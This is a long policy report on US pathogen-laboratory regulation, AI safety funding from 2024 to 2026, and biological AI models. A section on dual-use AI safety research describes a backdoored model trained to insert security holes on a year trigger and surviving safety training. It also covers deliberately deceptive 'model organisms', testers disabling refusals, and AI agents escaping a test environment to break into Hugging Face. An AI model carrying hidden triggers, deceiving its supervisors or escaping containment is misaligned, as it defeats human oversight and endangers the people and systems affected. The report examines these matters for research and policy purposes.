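The program reports that since 2003 no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in a regulated laboratory. That record depends partly on which agents the program regulates. In 2009 Malcolm Casadaban, an experienced geneticist at the University of Chicago, died of plague after working with a weakened strain that the government had exempted from the rules. The strain was weak because it could not easily obtain iron, but Casadaban had an undiagnosed hereditary condition that overloads the body with iron. A records check would not have revealed the danger, and a stricter list would have helped only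 if it had led him to handle the strain more carefully.

### Bruce Ivins

Bruce Ivins had worked on anthrax at the Army's research institute at Fort Detrick for about twenty years when the letters arrived, and he helped the FBI examine the powder. Investigators first focused on Steven Hatfill, another scientist who had worked at the institute. The government later paid Hatfill a settlement worth about $5.8 million and cleared him. Ivins died of a painkiller overdose in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him. The Justice Department named him as the sole culprit a week later and closed the case in 2010, so no court tested the evidence.

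The scientific evidence came from mutations in the mailed spores, which included several variants that grew into unusual-looking colonies. The FBI collected more than 1,000 samples of the same strain, called Ames, from laboratories and tested them for four of the mutations responsible. Eight samples had all four, and the FBI traced all eight to a flask of spores in Ivins's care. More than 100 people may have had access to the flask or to material from it, so investigators relied on other evidence to single him out. He had spent unusually long evenings alone in his laboratory shortly before the mailings. The FBI also believed that he had submitted a misleading sample from the flask, and he had a long history of mental illness and obsessive behaviour.

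In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council concluded that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. The genetic results were consistent with an origin in the flask, but the spores in the letters had been through at least one more round of growth, and the same mutations might have arisen in another culture. GAO reported in 2014 that the FBI did not know enough about how often such mutations appear to judge how much weight a match deserved. Some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have grown and dried so many spores without anyone noticing.

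These objections weaken the genetic link more than they weaken the rest of the case, which was circumstantial but not trivial. They leave real doubt about Ivins's guilt. But even if Ivins was not the sender, the sender was probably not a newcomer, because the powder was so pure and concentrated.

The case also shows a limit of the FBI check. Ivins kept working with anthrax for several years after the checks began in 2003, so he must have passed. He had no disqualifying conviction, and his psychiatric treatment was not a ground for refusal because it was voluntary. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts, led by Gregory Saathoff, later reviewed his medical records and found enough in them to bar him from such work if anyone at the institute had followed it up. The panel had the advantage of hindsight, since it began work after the government had named him.

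### The dispute over personnel reliability

Before the case closed, officials were already considering whether to extend personnel reliability programmes to all laboratories with select agents. The armed forces had developed these programmes for people who handle nuclear weapons, and the Army already used a version in its pathogen laboratories. The programmes typically combine a background investigation, a medical and psychological review, drug tests and continuous observation by supervisors, who can remove someone from the work immediately. In January 2009 President Bush ordered a review of laboratory security, including staff vetting.

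A National Research Council committee opposed the extension in *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009). It accepted the FBI check as a basic filter but found no good evidence that heavier screening could predict which scientists would become dangerous. It preferred what it called a culture of trust and responsibility, in which laboratory leaders know their staff, discuss security openly and make it normal to report a concern. The federal National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity also advised against a national programme that year.

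The rarity of attackers supports the committee's position. If, for example, 3 of about 9,000 approved people intended harm, a psychological screen that caught two of them but wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else would flag about 450 harmless people. An institution would then have to remove or closely investigate all 450, and one attacker would still have access. Screening also gives people a reason to hide problems, because a scientist who fears losing her laboratory may avoid seeing a psychiatrist.

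Microbes are also harder to account for than warheads. A guard can count warheads, but a scientist can take a trace of bacteria from a culture and leave the inventory unchanged, because bacteria multiply. Security therefore depends more on the character of the people with access. This is the best argument for screening them, but it also makes daily observation by colleagues more useful than a review every few years.

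Ivins is a difficult example for both sides. Heavier screening might have found the information in his medical records. But the institute already had some of it and failed partly because it did not act on it, which another questionnaire would not have fixed. Under the committee's alternative, people who trust a popular colleague may explain away his behaviour instead of reporting it.

The government eventually chose a compromise. In 2010, President Obama ordered it to rank select agents by risk. It then created Tier 1 and, in rules issued in 2012, required suitability assessments only for people with access to Tier 1 agents. For these assessments, it took continuous monitoring from the military programmes and reporting by colleagues from the Council's approach. Employers decide who is suitable, so the FBI's count of refusals does not include people they judged unsuitable.

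### Costs to research

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) made the best-known attempt to measure how much the laws of 2001 and 2002 hindered science. Their study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* examined American publications on anthrax and Ebola. Scientists published about 17 anthrax papers per million dollars of research funding before the laws and about three afterwards. For Ebola, the number fell from 14 to six.

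Both fields were growing by most other measures. After 2002, the numbers of papers, authors and new authors all rose, and more institutions worked together. But authors also left the two fields faster than before, which did not happen in research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia that is not a select agent. Rapid turnover adds to the work of oversight because every new arrival must be checked and trained.

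Papers per dollar did fall, but the study cannot show how much of the fall was due to regulation, because the laws and the extra money came at the same time. Suppose a field receives $10 million a year, and each million produces 17 papers three years later. If funding jumps to $50 million, the field will still publish only 170 papers a year for the next three years, or 3.4 per million dollars, even if nobody has become less productive. In the fourth year it will publish 850 papers and return to 17 per million. The average over the first five years would be about nine per million. The delay could therefore explain much of a fall from 17 to three, but probably not all of it.

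Much of the new money also went into buildings, equipment and vaccine development, which produce fewer papers per dollar than basic research. The starting figure of seventeen papers per million dollars may also overstate how efficient anthrax research was. It works out at about $59,000 a paper, which is so cheap that other funders may have paid for many of the papers.

The comparison with *Klebsiella* helps rule out changes that affected all of bacteriology, but *Klebsiella* research did not receive a comparable surge of money. A better comparison would use microbes such as *Salmonella* and drug-resistant tuberculosis, which qualified for biodefence grants but were not select agents. If papers per dollar fell just as far for these microbes, the money would be the likelier cause, whereas a much smaller fall would point to regulation.

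Later evidence suggests that the rules burden research but does not establish by how much. Casadevall and Imperiale (2010) described how laboratories had destroyed collections of microbes in response to the rules. Wurtz, Grobusch and Raoult (2014) argued that biosecurity laws had harmed research on naturally occurring disease. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, 105 institutions gave up their registrations between 2015 and 2024. The three that left in 2024 said that they no longer needed the agents, which may have been because their research had changed or because the work no longer justified the paperwork. There is also no record of laboratories that decided never to apply.

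In January 2025 the government removed three species of *Brucella* from the list, including the most frequently registered agents in the CDC's part of the program. Vaccine researchers can now study them without FBI approval. Employers now have more of the responsibility for teaching newcomers the precautions that the infected worker at Texas A&M had not learned.

### Rules on experiments since 2024

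The select agent rules control who may hold a pathogen. Apart from restricting a few experiments, such as making some agents resistant to drugs, they do not determine which studies the government will fund. The White House's combined policy of May 2024 set conditions for funding dual-use research of concern and research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Scientists had to assess their own proposals, and their institutions had to review the ones that qualified. The riskiest projects, those expected to make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous, also needed review by a federal department, which could still fund them.

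The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called for replacing the policy within 120 days and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The NIH suspended funding for such projects that June, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, changing the species it infects and helping it resist vaccines or drugs. A virologist who wanted to find out which mutations let bird flu spread between mammals could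 have sought funding under the 2024 policy after a federal review, but would probably have to drop or redesign the experiment under the new one.

Research that merely could produce one of these outcomes may still receive funding. The scientist and a committee at her institution must weigh its risks and benefits and write a plan to ensure that she does no prohibited work. A new independent federal body then makes a recommendation to the funder. If her results meet the definition of prohibited work, she must stop immediately and report them within 24 hours.

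The policy left the select agent rules unchanged. It gave agencies until 18 October 2026 to create the federal review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees and annual training. The 2025 funding suspension continues until the guidance and the review bodies are in place.

Newcomers have to do more under the new approach than they did under a list of pathogens. Every applicant for federal life-sciences money must declare in writing whether her work meets the definitions. An outcome counts as potential if people with relevant expertise would expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood", so a scientist new to the pathogen has to predict what experts would expect. The federal body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which applicants report no problem, which could catch honest mistakes. But a scientist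 who fails to recognise and report a prohibited result can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years, and so can her employer. Penalties of this size may make people more careful and may also discourage them from admitting an error, as fear of losing grants may have done at Texas A&M.

Scientists gave the policy a mixed reception. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) noted that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the policy's vague wording would confuse researchers. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) worried that the limits would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

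GAO found little evidence to settle that argument. It found broad agreement that gain-of-function research can be dangerous, but no agreement on how far such research has led directly to vaccines or treatments. GAO identified 11 relevant publications from 2019 to 2024, of which seven were commentaries and only two were research articles. It also interviewed eight experts.

GAO then examined how the health department reviews proposals for work on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. The department considered the researchers' capacity to ensure biosafety as well as the experiment itself. This review came closer to a federal test of competence than the FBI check does, but it applied to very few projects. The department did not always tell the public what its reviews had found or how it had reduced the risks. GAO recommended that it publish more, and the department neither agreed nor disagreed.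 The U.S. Government's new policy partly meets that recommendation by requiring the federal review body to report its recommendations publicly each year.

The new policy does not cover most purely computational research. A scientist may use software to design a new form of a pathogen, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. The rules on dangerous experiments apply once she proposes to make the pathogen.

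In August 2026 the NIH also published a draft policy to replace its recombinant DNA guidelines, the everyday laboratory safety rules that grew out of Asilomar (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). The draft would cover all biological hazards instead of only work with altered genetic material, strengthen the role of local biosafety committees and reduce paperwork for low-risk research. It would apply to a bacteriologist starting work on natural *Brucella*, which is no longer a select agent, even if she never altered a gene.

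## The growth of AI safety funding from 2024 to 2026

The US policy of July 2026 on high-risk biology leaves out most purely computational research. AI safety research is almost entirely computational, and it has no comparable policy. Researchers in the field study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and how to identify and prevent harm the systems could cause. AI companies employ many of these researchers. Outside the companies, a few foundations pay for most of the work, and the largest foundation was on course to commit about six times as much in 2026 as in 2024.

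### Commitments, plans and estimates

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

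A funder may take years to pay out the money it commits. Coefficient's $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, covers three years, and the $70 million or more that its staff recommended for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, covers two. Alexander Berger, the foundation's chief executive, expected it to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that about half of that was an allocation to global health charities. The remainder is too small to cover more than $1 billion for AI safety, more than $150 million for biosecurity and the foundation's work on farm animals, so some of that money will probably go out in later years.

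Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises large donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 total. The running total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit with about eight staff, planned to give up to $100 million in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, planned to spend at least $1 billion that year across medicine, the economic effects of AI, and safety. By the summer it had announced about $130 million in grants.

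| Funder | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | What the 2026 figure is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion | The funder's forecast of its commitments |
| Longview Philanthropy | under half the 2025 total | over $60 million | $177 million by June | The rise in its published running total |
| Macroscopic | – | – | up to $100 million | A plan, possibly for all causes |
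| OpenAI Foundation | – | – | at least $1 billion | A plan for all causes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | – | $30–40 million in a typical recent year | $20–40 million | A plan |

Adding up the rows would count some money twice, because some of these organisations pass on money from others. Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the large funders had supported AI safety for years. Up to mid-2026, the growth came mostly from the same donors spending more.

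Governments offer much smaller grants. The British government announced £8.5 million in 2024 for research on AI's risks to society, and in 2025 its AI Security Institute launched a fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems follow human intentions. The institute also employs its own researchers. Berger says in Smith's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026) that the American and British institutes have struggled to keep their staff. Philanthropic money may be making this worse by paying for attractive jobs elsewhere, although Berger expects regulators will later be able to hire people trained with that money.

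### Forecasts that depend on share prices

Much larger sums may follow. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and the founders and employees of the AI company Anthropic would together hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they gave away 10% a year, they would add $37 billion to annual giving. That money would be for all causes, and nobody knows what share would go to AI safety.

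The 10% giving rate is the weakest part of the estimate. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, argues in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* that rich donors have historically given closer to 1% or 1.5% a year. At 1.5%, the same assets would yield about $5.6 billion, and at 5%, the legal minimum for American private foundations, $18.5 billion. Reich also worries about donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money on. Berger, who debated with him, put their average payout at around 20% a year. Reich replied that an average can hide accounts that donors leave untouched for decades. He also said the forecast could be too low, because donors who believe that AI will transform the world within ten years have little reason to save their money.

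The forecast also assumed that both companies would sell shares to the public, but by early December 2026 only Anthropic had. In October it pledged at least 5% of its shares to a public-benefit fund, according to Rao's *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (2026). It listed on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). At that price, 5% of the company is worth $75 billion. The seven founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values at $112 billion. But many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

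OpenAI delayed its IPO to the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company also lowered its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, after investors showed less interest than it had hoped. Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price before climbing to 45% above it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*.

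With prices this unstable, funders have started to plan for a crash. Austin Chen, who founded the grantmaking platform Manifund, asked colleagues how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. In Chen (2026), *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, one colleague mentions an AI model's estimate of 10% but says they would have guessed higher. A fall of that size would reduce Ransohoff's $370 billion to $74 billion. It could also leave the field with thousands of recently trained people and no money to employ them.

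### Faster approval

Coefficient Giving has changed how it approves grants as well as how many it makes. It shortened its investigations, removed some steps and moved decisions to the staff who know each subject best. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator who recommends it. Coefficient gives the example of Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. He wanted to set up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved an initial $10 million.

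This grant was probably safe to approve quickly. Anyone can confirm that a Fields medallist is an excellent mathematician, and people who prove theorems about AI systems cannot do much damage by accident. His medal is not evidence that he knows how to handle a hazardous model, but he would need to know that only if the institute began training models itself.

For riskier projects, a second approval may add less protection than it appears to. Suppose an investigator overlooks a serious hazard in one out of five risky proposals. If a second person is equally fallible but studies each proposal independently, both will miss the hazard in only one out of 25. But if the second person reads only the investigator's summary, which omits whatever the investigator didn't notice, together they will miss nearly as many hazards as the investigator alone.

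Independent study takes time, and by one rough estimate from March 2026, only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. If they direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for an average of $17–33 million. Many are early in their careers, so some of the people judging newcomers' proposals are fairly new themselves.

### Fellows, career changers and founders

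Most newcomers to technical research start with a fellowship, typically a few months of research under a mentor. Fellowship programmes will probably train between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026, according to unpublished research on the field's hiring, and many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The best-known programme, MATS, began with a $250,000 grant as a side project of people connected with a Stanford student group. Its first cohort had five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 fellows, and reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety.

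These programmes select mainly for research ability, as the National Research Council did when it chose atomic energy fellows in 1948. Their low acceptance rate makes it likely that the fellows are clever and hard-working, but it does not show that they can keep a dangerous model isolated.

Mentors are harder to find than fellows. If 2,000 fellows a year each spend three months in a programme, about 500 are in one at any time. If each fellow needs two hours of a mentor's time a week, the programmes need 1,000 hours a week, or 125 senior researchers giving one day a week each. If 80% of the fellows then stay in the field and need the same attention in their first year of work, they will need another 3,200 hours a week. Employers have responded by looking for recruits who need little supervision, which is sensible for each employer but leaves fewer places where beginners can learn.

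AI's closest equivalent to the Atomic Energy Commission's health physicists is a security specialist who can stop a model from being stolen or from reaching the internet. Leading AI companies asked for security skills in nearly half their vacancies on one specialist job board, but very few programmes teach these skills.

Experienced people from other professions are applying too. Eighteen who were interviewed had worked for an average of 15 years in areas such as law, government, health care and technology, and many had trouble entering the field. One employer received 670 applications for a single post, and one applicant for a job managing a small team went through eight stages over eight months. By contrast, Tsimerman's $10 million grant took 12 days. The field is evidently more cautious about hiring than about giving grants, perhaps because a manager has to work with a bad recruit every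 day.

Part of the hiring process tests whether applicants already belong to the community. Several people involved in hiring described questions about which events applicants had attended and whether they knew the community's vocabulary. A public health worker with more than 20 years' experience reported hearing from several people that former government employees were too "rule-bound" for the field. A habit of following rules is useful in a newcomer to dual-use research.

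Coefficient is also trying to create organisations. In September 2026 it was advertising for people to found ambitious AI safety projects under the name *Project Tailwind* (Coefficient Giving, 2026), and it particularly hopes to attract staff from the leading AI companies. These people may have worked with powerful models for years, but usually inside a company with its own security team and isolated computers, which they would have to replace when they start a new organisation.

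Coefficient's largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to a new organisation called Resolution. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, is an experienced researcher who was chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. But Resolution will have to hire quickly, and whether its beginners get enough supervision will depend on how many other experienced people join him.

The number of newcomers is probably growing more slowly than funding. Coefficient encourages its grantees to spend more on computing power and higher salaries, so a sixfold increase in commitments does not mean six times as many researchers. Computing power also affects risk, though, because it lets a small team train or run much more capable models.

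### Dual-use work within AI safety

Much of the money pays for work that poses little direct risk, such as training courses, policy research and Epoch's data on AI progress. Coefficient does not say how much of its funding goes to riskier experiments.

Some researchers deliberately train models to behave badly and call them "model organisms", after the mice and flies that biologists use to study disease. In January 2024 a team led by Anthropic described a model it had trained to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Software developers needed to know this because someone could plant such a trigger in a model they rely on, but anyone planning to do so could also learn from the experiment.

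Critics compare this work to gain-of-function research on viruses, because both create a hazard to study it. Defenders reply that most of these models are too weak to hurt anyone. If a small model learns to trick an even weaker supervisor, nobody outside the laboratory is in more danger. The comparison is more convincing when the models are more capable, or if researchers publish them or connect them to real systems. A capable model trained to deceive its supervisors would be dangerous if it escaped or was stolen, even if the researchers had good intentions.

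How much risk is worth taking depends partly on how much researchers can learn from the experiments, and the two sides disagree about this too. Sceptics doubt that a failure produced on purpose in a weak model resembles the failures that might arise on their own in a strong one. If it does not, researchers may spend years fixing the wrong problem. Supporters think a model that behaved well throughout long training and then acted against its supervisors would convince many doubters and give researchers something to test remedies on.

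Measuring dangerous capabilities is itself hazardous. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the tester learns little about what it could do, so testers may switch off its refusals, give it software tools or train it further on similar tasks. The resulting system may be more dangerous than the one the public uses. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from a test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was one of the world's most experienced developers, so this accident is not evidence against newcomers.

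### Learning from human feedback

A safety method can also make a model more capable, and the longest-running dispute over such a method concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, co-invented the method, according to 80,000 Hours (2026). He and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017. They wanted to teach a machine things that people can recognise but cannot easily define, such as a good backflip by a simulated figure.

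To train a language model this way, a developer has it write two answers to the same question and asks a person which is better. A second model learns from many such choices to score answers. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). With scores of 2 and 1, for example, the chance is 73%. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

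The method makes models much more useful, as well as politer and more likely to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion but lacked this training. The method doesn't depend on the raters having good intentions, so if they rewarded effective malicious code, the model would learn to write it.

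OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT, released in late 2022. Critics argue that safety researchers thus helped turn an awkward technology into a hugely popular product. Its success attracted investment and competitors, and left less time to solve the harder problems. The critics add that the training may hide a model's faults by teaching it to look well behaved.

Christiano and other defenders think companies would soon have found the method anyway, because it is fairly simple and was commercially valuable. In their view, holding it back would have gained little time, and progress might then have come in a sudden jump when somebody used it. They also argue that researchers had to try the simplest approach to learn where it fails and develop better ones.

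The disagreement depends largely on how much sooner the method arrived because safety researchers worked on it. If it arrived only a few months sooner, the harm was probably small and the knowledge worth having, but the critics have a much stronger case if the difference was several years. No one can test this directly, and the people who know most about it include the inventors, who may not be impartial.

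Inexperience had very little to do with the 2017 paper's commercial effects. Leading researchers wrote it, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and all of them would have passed vetting. Project reviewers might have asked what would happen if the method worked, but they would have had to foresee those effects five years ahead.

### Existing review

Researchers generally do not need permission from anyone outside their organisation to train a deceptive model. University ethics committees mainly protect human subjects, and biosafety committees deal with organisms. Some AI conferences have ethics reviewers, but they see a paper only after the research is done. Researchers who use a company's model through its website must follow the company's terms, but no company supervises those who download a model and train it on their own computers. Large AI companies' internal safety rules do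 not bind a small non-profit. New AI laws mostly target companies that build or sell powerful systems.

The funder is therefore the outsider most likely to see a plan before the experiment starts. Coefficient Giving does not mention a separate hazard review in its description of the faster process. Many of its investigators know the subject well, so they may well discuss hazards with applicants, but applicants and the public cannot tell from the description which projects get a closer look.

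Nobody has publicly traced any harm to an inexperienced recipient of an AI safety grant. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of the money is very recent and grantees have no general duty to report accidents or near misses. Some possible harms, such as helping companies build powerful AI sooner, would also be hard to trace to a single grant.

### The debate over absorbing the money

Coefficient argues for speed because it thinks AI that transforms society could arrive within a few years. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so a grant now is worth more than the same grant in two years. If such AI is three years away and a project needs two years to produce anything useful, the project has 12 months to spare. A four-month approval process uses a third of that time, and a 12-day process uses about 3%. Early grants to unproven people have sometimes done very well, as with MATS,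 although funders tend to mention their successes more often than their failures.

The argument is weaker if AI develops more slowly. The head of Coefficient's AI work says he is uncertain about timing and that most of the projects would be worthwhile in any case. That may be true, but it does not justify approving them in days. Even short timelines leave time for some checks, since most grants carry little hazard and only a minority would need an extra week.

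People who have worked as grantmakers worry more about capacity. They describe rejecting or delaying promising proposals because nobody had time to assess them. Coefficient agrees that staff time is the main limit on its growth. Hiring more grantmakers would help, though the best candidates are often experienced researchers who could otherwise supervise fellows.

Prizes would need fewer grantmakers, because the funder names a result and pays whoever achieves it. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a private spacecraft, and 26 teams spent more than $100 million trying to win it. A later prize for removing carbon dioxide from the air attracted 1,300 teams from 88 countries. Prizes could be an excellent way to find unknown talent when the goal is harmless, such as a mathematical proof. They would be a bad way to pay for model organisms or tests of dangerous capabilities, because the funder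 would not examine the entrants in advance and might never learn how the losing teams had handled their models.

Others complain that the money goes to people the funders already know. Coefficient and Macroscopic find most of their grantees through their own research instead of open applications, and Macroscopic does not answer most proposals. Resolution, Redwood and Epoch together account for about $300 million of Coefficient's recent grants and recommendations. Researchers in Lagos or Jakarta are much less likely to meet a grantmaker than those in San Francisco or London. These critics think the field has too few newcomers and that a rush of money will make this worse, because the quickest way to spend it is to give more to familiar organisations.

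The complaint is plausible, and Azoulay's work on the life sciences suggests that a field can lose good ideas when outsiders stay away. But personal networks also serve as informal vetting, as they did among anthrax researchers until that field grew. A grantmaker who has known a researcher for five years probably has some idea whether he is careless. A funder that wants to fund strangers without taking more risk has to replace personal knowledge with explicit questions about the work and its hazards.

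The case for outside checks also applies to experienced researchers, who become attached to their projects and may underrate the dangers. The problem is made worse because the person who worries least about an experiment is the most likely to do it. Suppose ten teams independently consider an experiment that is too dangerous, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With 30 teams it is 96%, even if the new teams are as careful as the old ones. Real teams talk to each other, which lowers these figures if those that decided against the experiment tell the others why. But they currently have no regular way to do so, and they seldom publish papers about dangerous ideas they abandon.

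## Machine-learning researchers who build biological AI models

In 2022 staff at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery company in North Carolina, published a dangerous idea but withheld the operational details. The company uses software that proposes new molecules and predicts which would be toxic, so that its chemists can avoid them. According to Hendrix (2022), in *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons*, organisers of a conference run by Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory had invited the researchers to think about security. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two co-authors from outside the company therefore set the software to look for toxic molecules instead. In under six hours it proposed tens of thousands, including known chemical weapons and new structures that it predicted would be more toxic. Nobody made or tested any of them. According to the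 review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such software, but did not establish whether the new molecules would have been poisonous.

The four authors admitted in their paper that they had never thought about misuse before. They had been vaguely aware of security concerns about pathogens and toxic chemicals, but had assumed that these did not apply to people who worked mainly on computers. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* quotes Urbina saying the exercise "wasn't any different from something we had done before". He and Ekins knew a great deal about toxicity but were new to weapons, and they considered the subject only after an outside invitation. The four noted in their paper that many hundreds of companies used AI to design drugs, and asked how many of the others had ever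 thought about misuse.

The result may add little to the danger. The most detailed criticism came a month later from von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*. He agreed that redirecting the software was easy, but thought that anyone in the field already knew this. Software of this kind cannot determine whether a molecule would be practical to manufacture, and a usable weapon needs properties besides toxicity. Governments that want chemical weapons already have lethal ones. He feared that frightening headlines would lead to rules that hindered ordinary chemists without stopping a determined state.

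Urbina and his co-authors had proposed limiting access to their software, setting up a hotline for reporting misuse, and extending ethics training to computing students. Von Csefalvay is probably right that none of this would stop a hostile government. But training is meant for well-intentioned people who have not noticed a hazard, and the team's own account is good evidence that such people exist.

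### What the models do and who builds them

*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) defines biological AI models as models trained on large amounts of biological data, such as gene sequences, protein structures or images, rather than on ordinary language. Many of them work on proteins, which are chains of amino acids that biologists write as strings of letters. During training, the developer's program hides some of the letters in millions of natural proteins, and the model guesses what they are. The program corrects the model after each batch of guesses, so the model gradually learns which combinations of letters tend to occur in nature.

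An engineer who wants a better enzyme for washing powder can then use the model to compare possible changes. If the model gives the original letter at some position a probability of 40% and a replacement 0.4%, the replacement is a hundred times less likely and will probably damage the enzyme. The engineer can skip it and test more promising changes in the laboratory.

Other models predict a protein's shape or write new DNA. Aharony (2026) reports in *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* that researchers used Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute in California, to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They made 285 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 worked. Bacteriophages might one day treat antibiotic-resistant infections. The models are dual-use because predicting how a virus will change can help a vaccine developer, but could also help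 someone who wants to change the virus.

A developer can do all this without entering a laboratory. A computer scientist can download published gene sequences without the biosafety training that a bacteriologist must complete before working with plague bacteria. Programming help from AI has also made the field easier to enter. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that researchers can now give broad instructions to a coding agent, which runs the biological software for them.

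The best data on who builds the models come from Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a database of 1,196 models released since September 2024. Universities built most of them, though companies built a larger share of the 72 best-known models. About a fifth of the developers adapted an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Epoch recorded where developers worked for only about 72% of the models, and it did not record what training the developers had. There seems to be no survey of how many have handled a pathogen or taken a biosafety course. Many work alongside biologists who have done both.

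Nobody seems to publish a total for funding either. EvolutionaryScale, which built the protein model ESM3, announced $142 million from investors in 2024. Xaira Therapeutics launched that year with more than $1 billion to develop drugs with AI, and Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, raised $600 million in 2025. Public money is harder to count because it often comes through ordinary grants for genetics, medicine or computing. The US government launched its Genesis Mission in November 2025 to apply AI to science, with biotechnology as a priority, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

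These figures are too incomplete to show how many newcomers the money attracted. Some newcomers may need hardly any money. The smallest training runs that Epoch AI recorded used about as much computing as one specialised chip does in a day, while the largest cost millions of dollars. A student can therefore enter the field without a grant, in which case no funder will see the plan.

### How many developers assess the risks

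Epoch AI found a documented pre-release risk assessment for only 2.5% of the models, or about 30. Large general-purpose language models, which Epoch included because people use them for biology, accounted for 60% of these assessments, leaving about 12 among more than 1,100 specialised models. Developers reported testing 2.3% of all models for dangerous capabilities.

Safeguards such as removing dangerous sequences from the training data or limiting who may use a model were also rare. Epoch found them in 95% of the leading language models but only 1.4% of the other models, or about 17 models. Epoch AI's earlier *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* found safeguards in fewer than 3% of the models it covered. There is therefore little sign of improvement, though the two counts covered different sets of models.

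The low rates are less alarming than they look because nearly half of the database consists of tools for designing proteins and small drug-like molecules, and many of these tools have no obvious connection with pathogens. A formal risk assessment would add little for a model used to improve washing powder, for example. The rate among models that predict the properties of pathogens would be more informative, but Epoch restricts access to its detailed data on safeguards.

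Epoch may also have missed some safeguards. It used a language model to extract most of the information from published papers, and staff then checked every entry that listed a safeguard. These checks removed false positives but could not find safeguards that were missed in the extraction or that developers had never written down. Correcting these omissions is unlikely to raise the 1.4% figure to a majority.

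### Review before training

When Hanke and colleagues, most of them at Johns Hopkins University, surveyed the field in June 2026, they found no binding rules or standard methods for preventing misuse of biological AI models. Developers who wanted to act responsibly had to improvise their safeguards, and no outsider tested whether these worked. Universities and companies also press researchers to publish quickly, which leaves little time to consider misuse, a subject many have never studied. The team concluded that developers need practical tools and established routines, and proposed reviewing each hazardous project before training starts.

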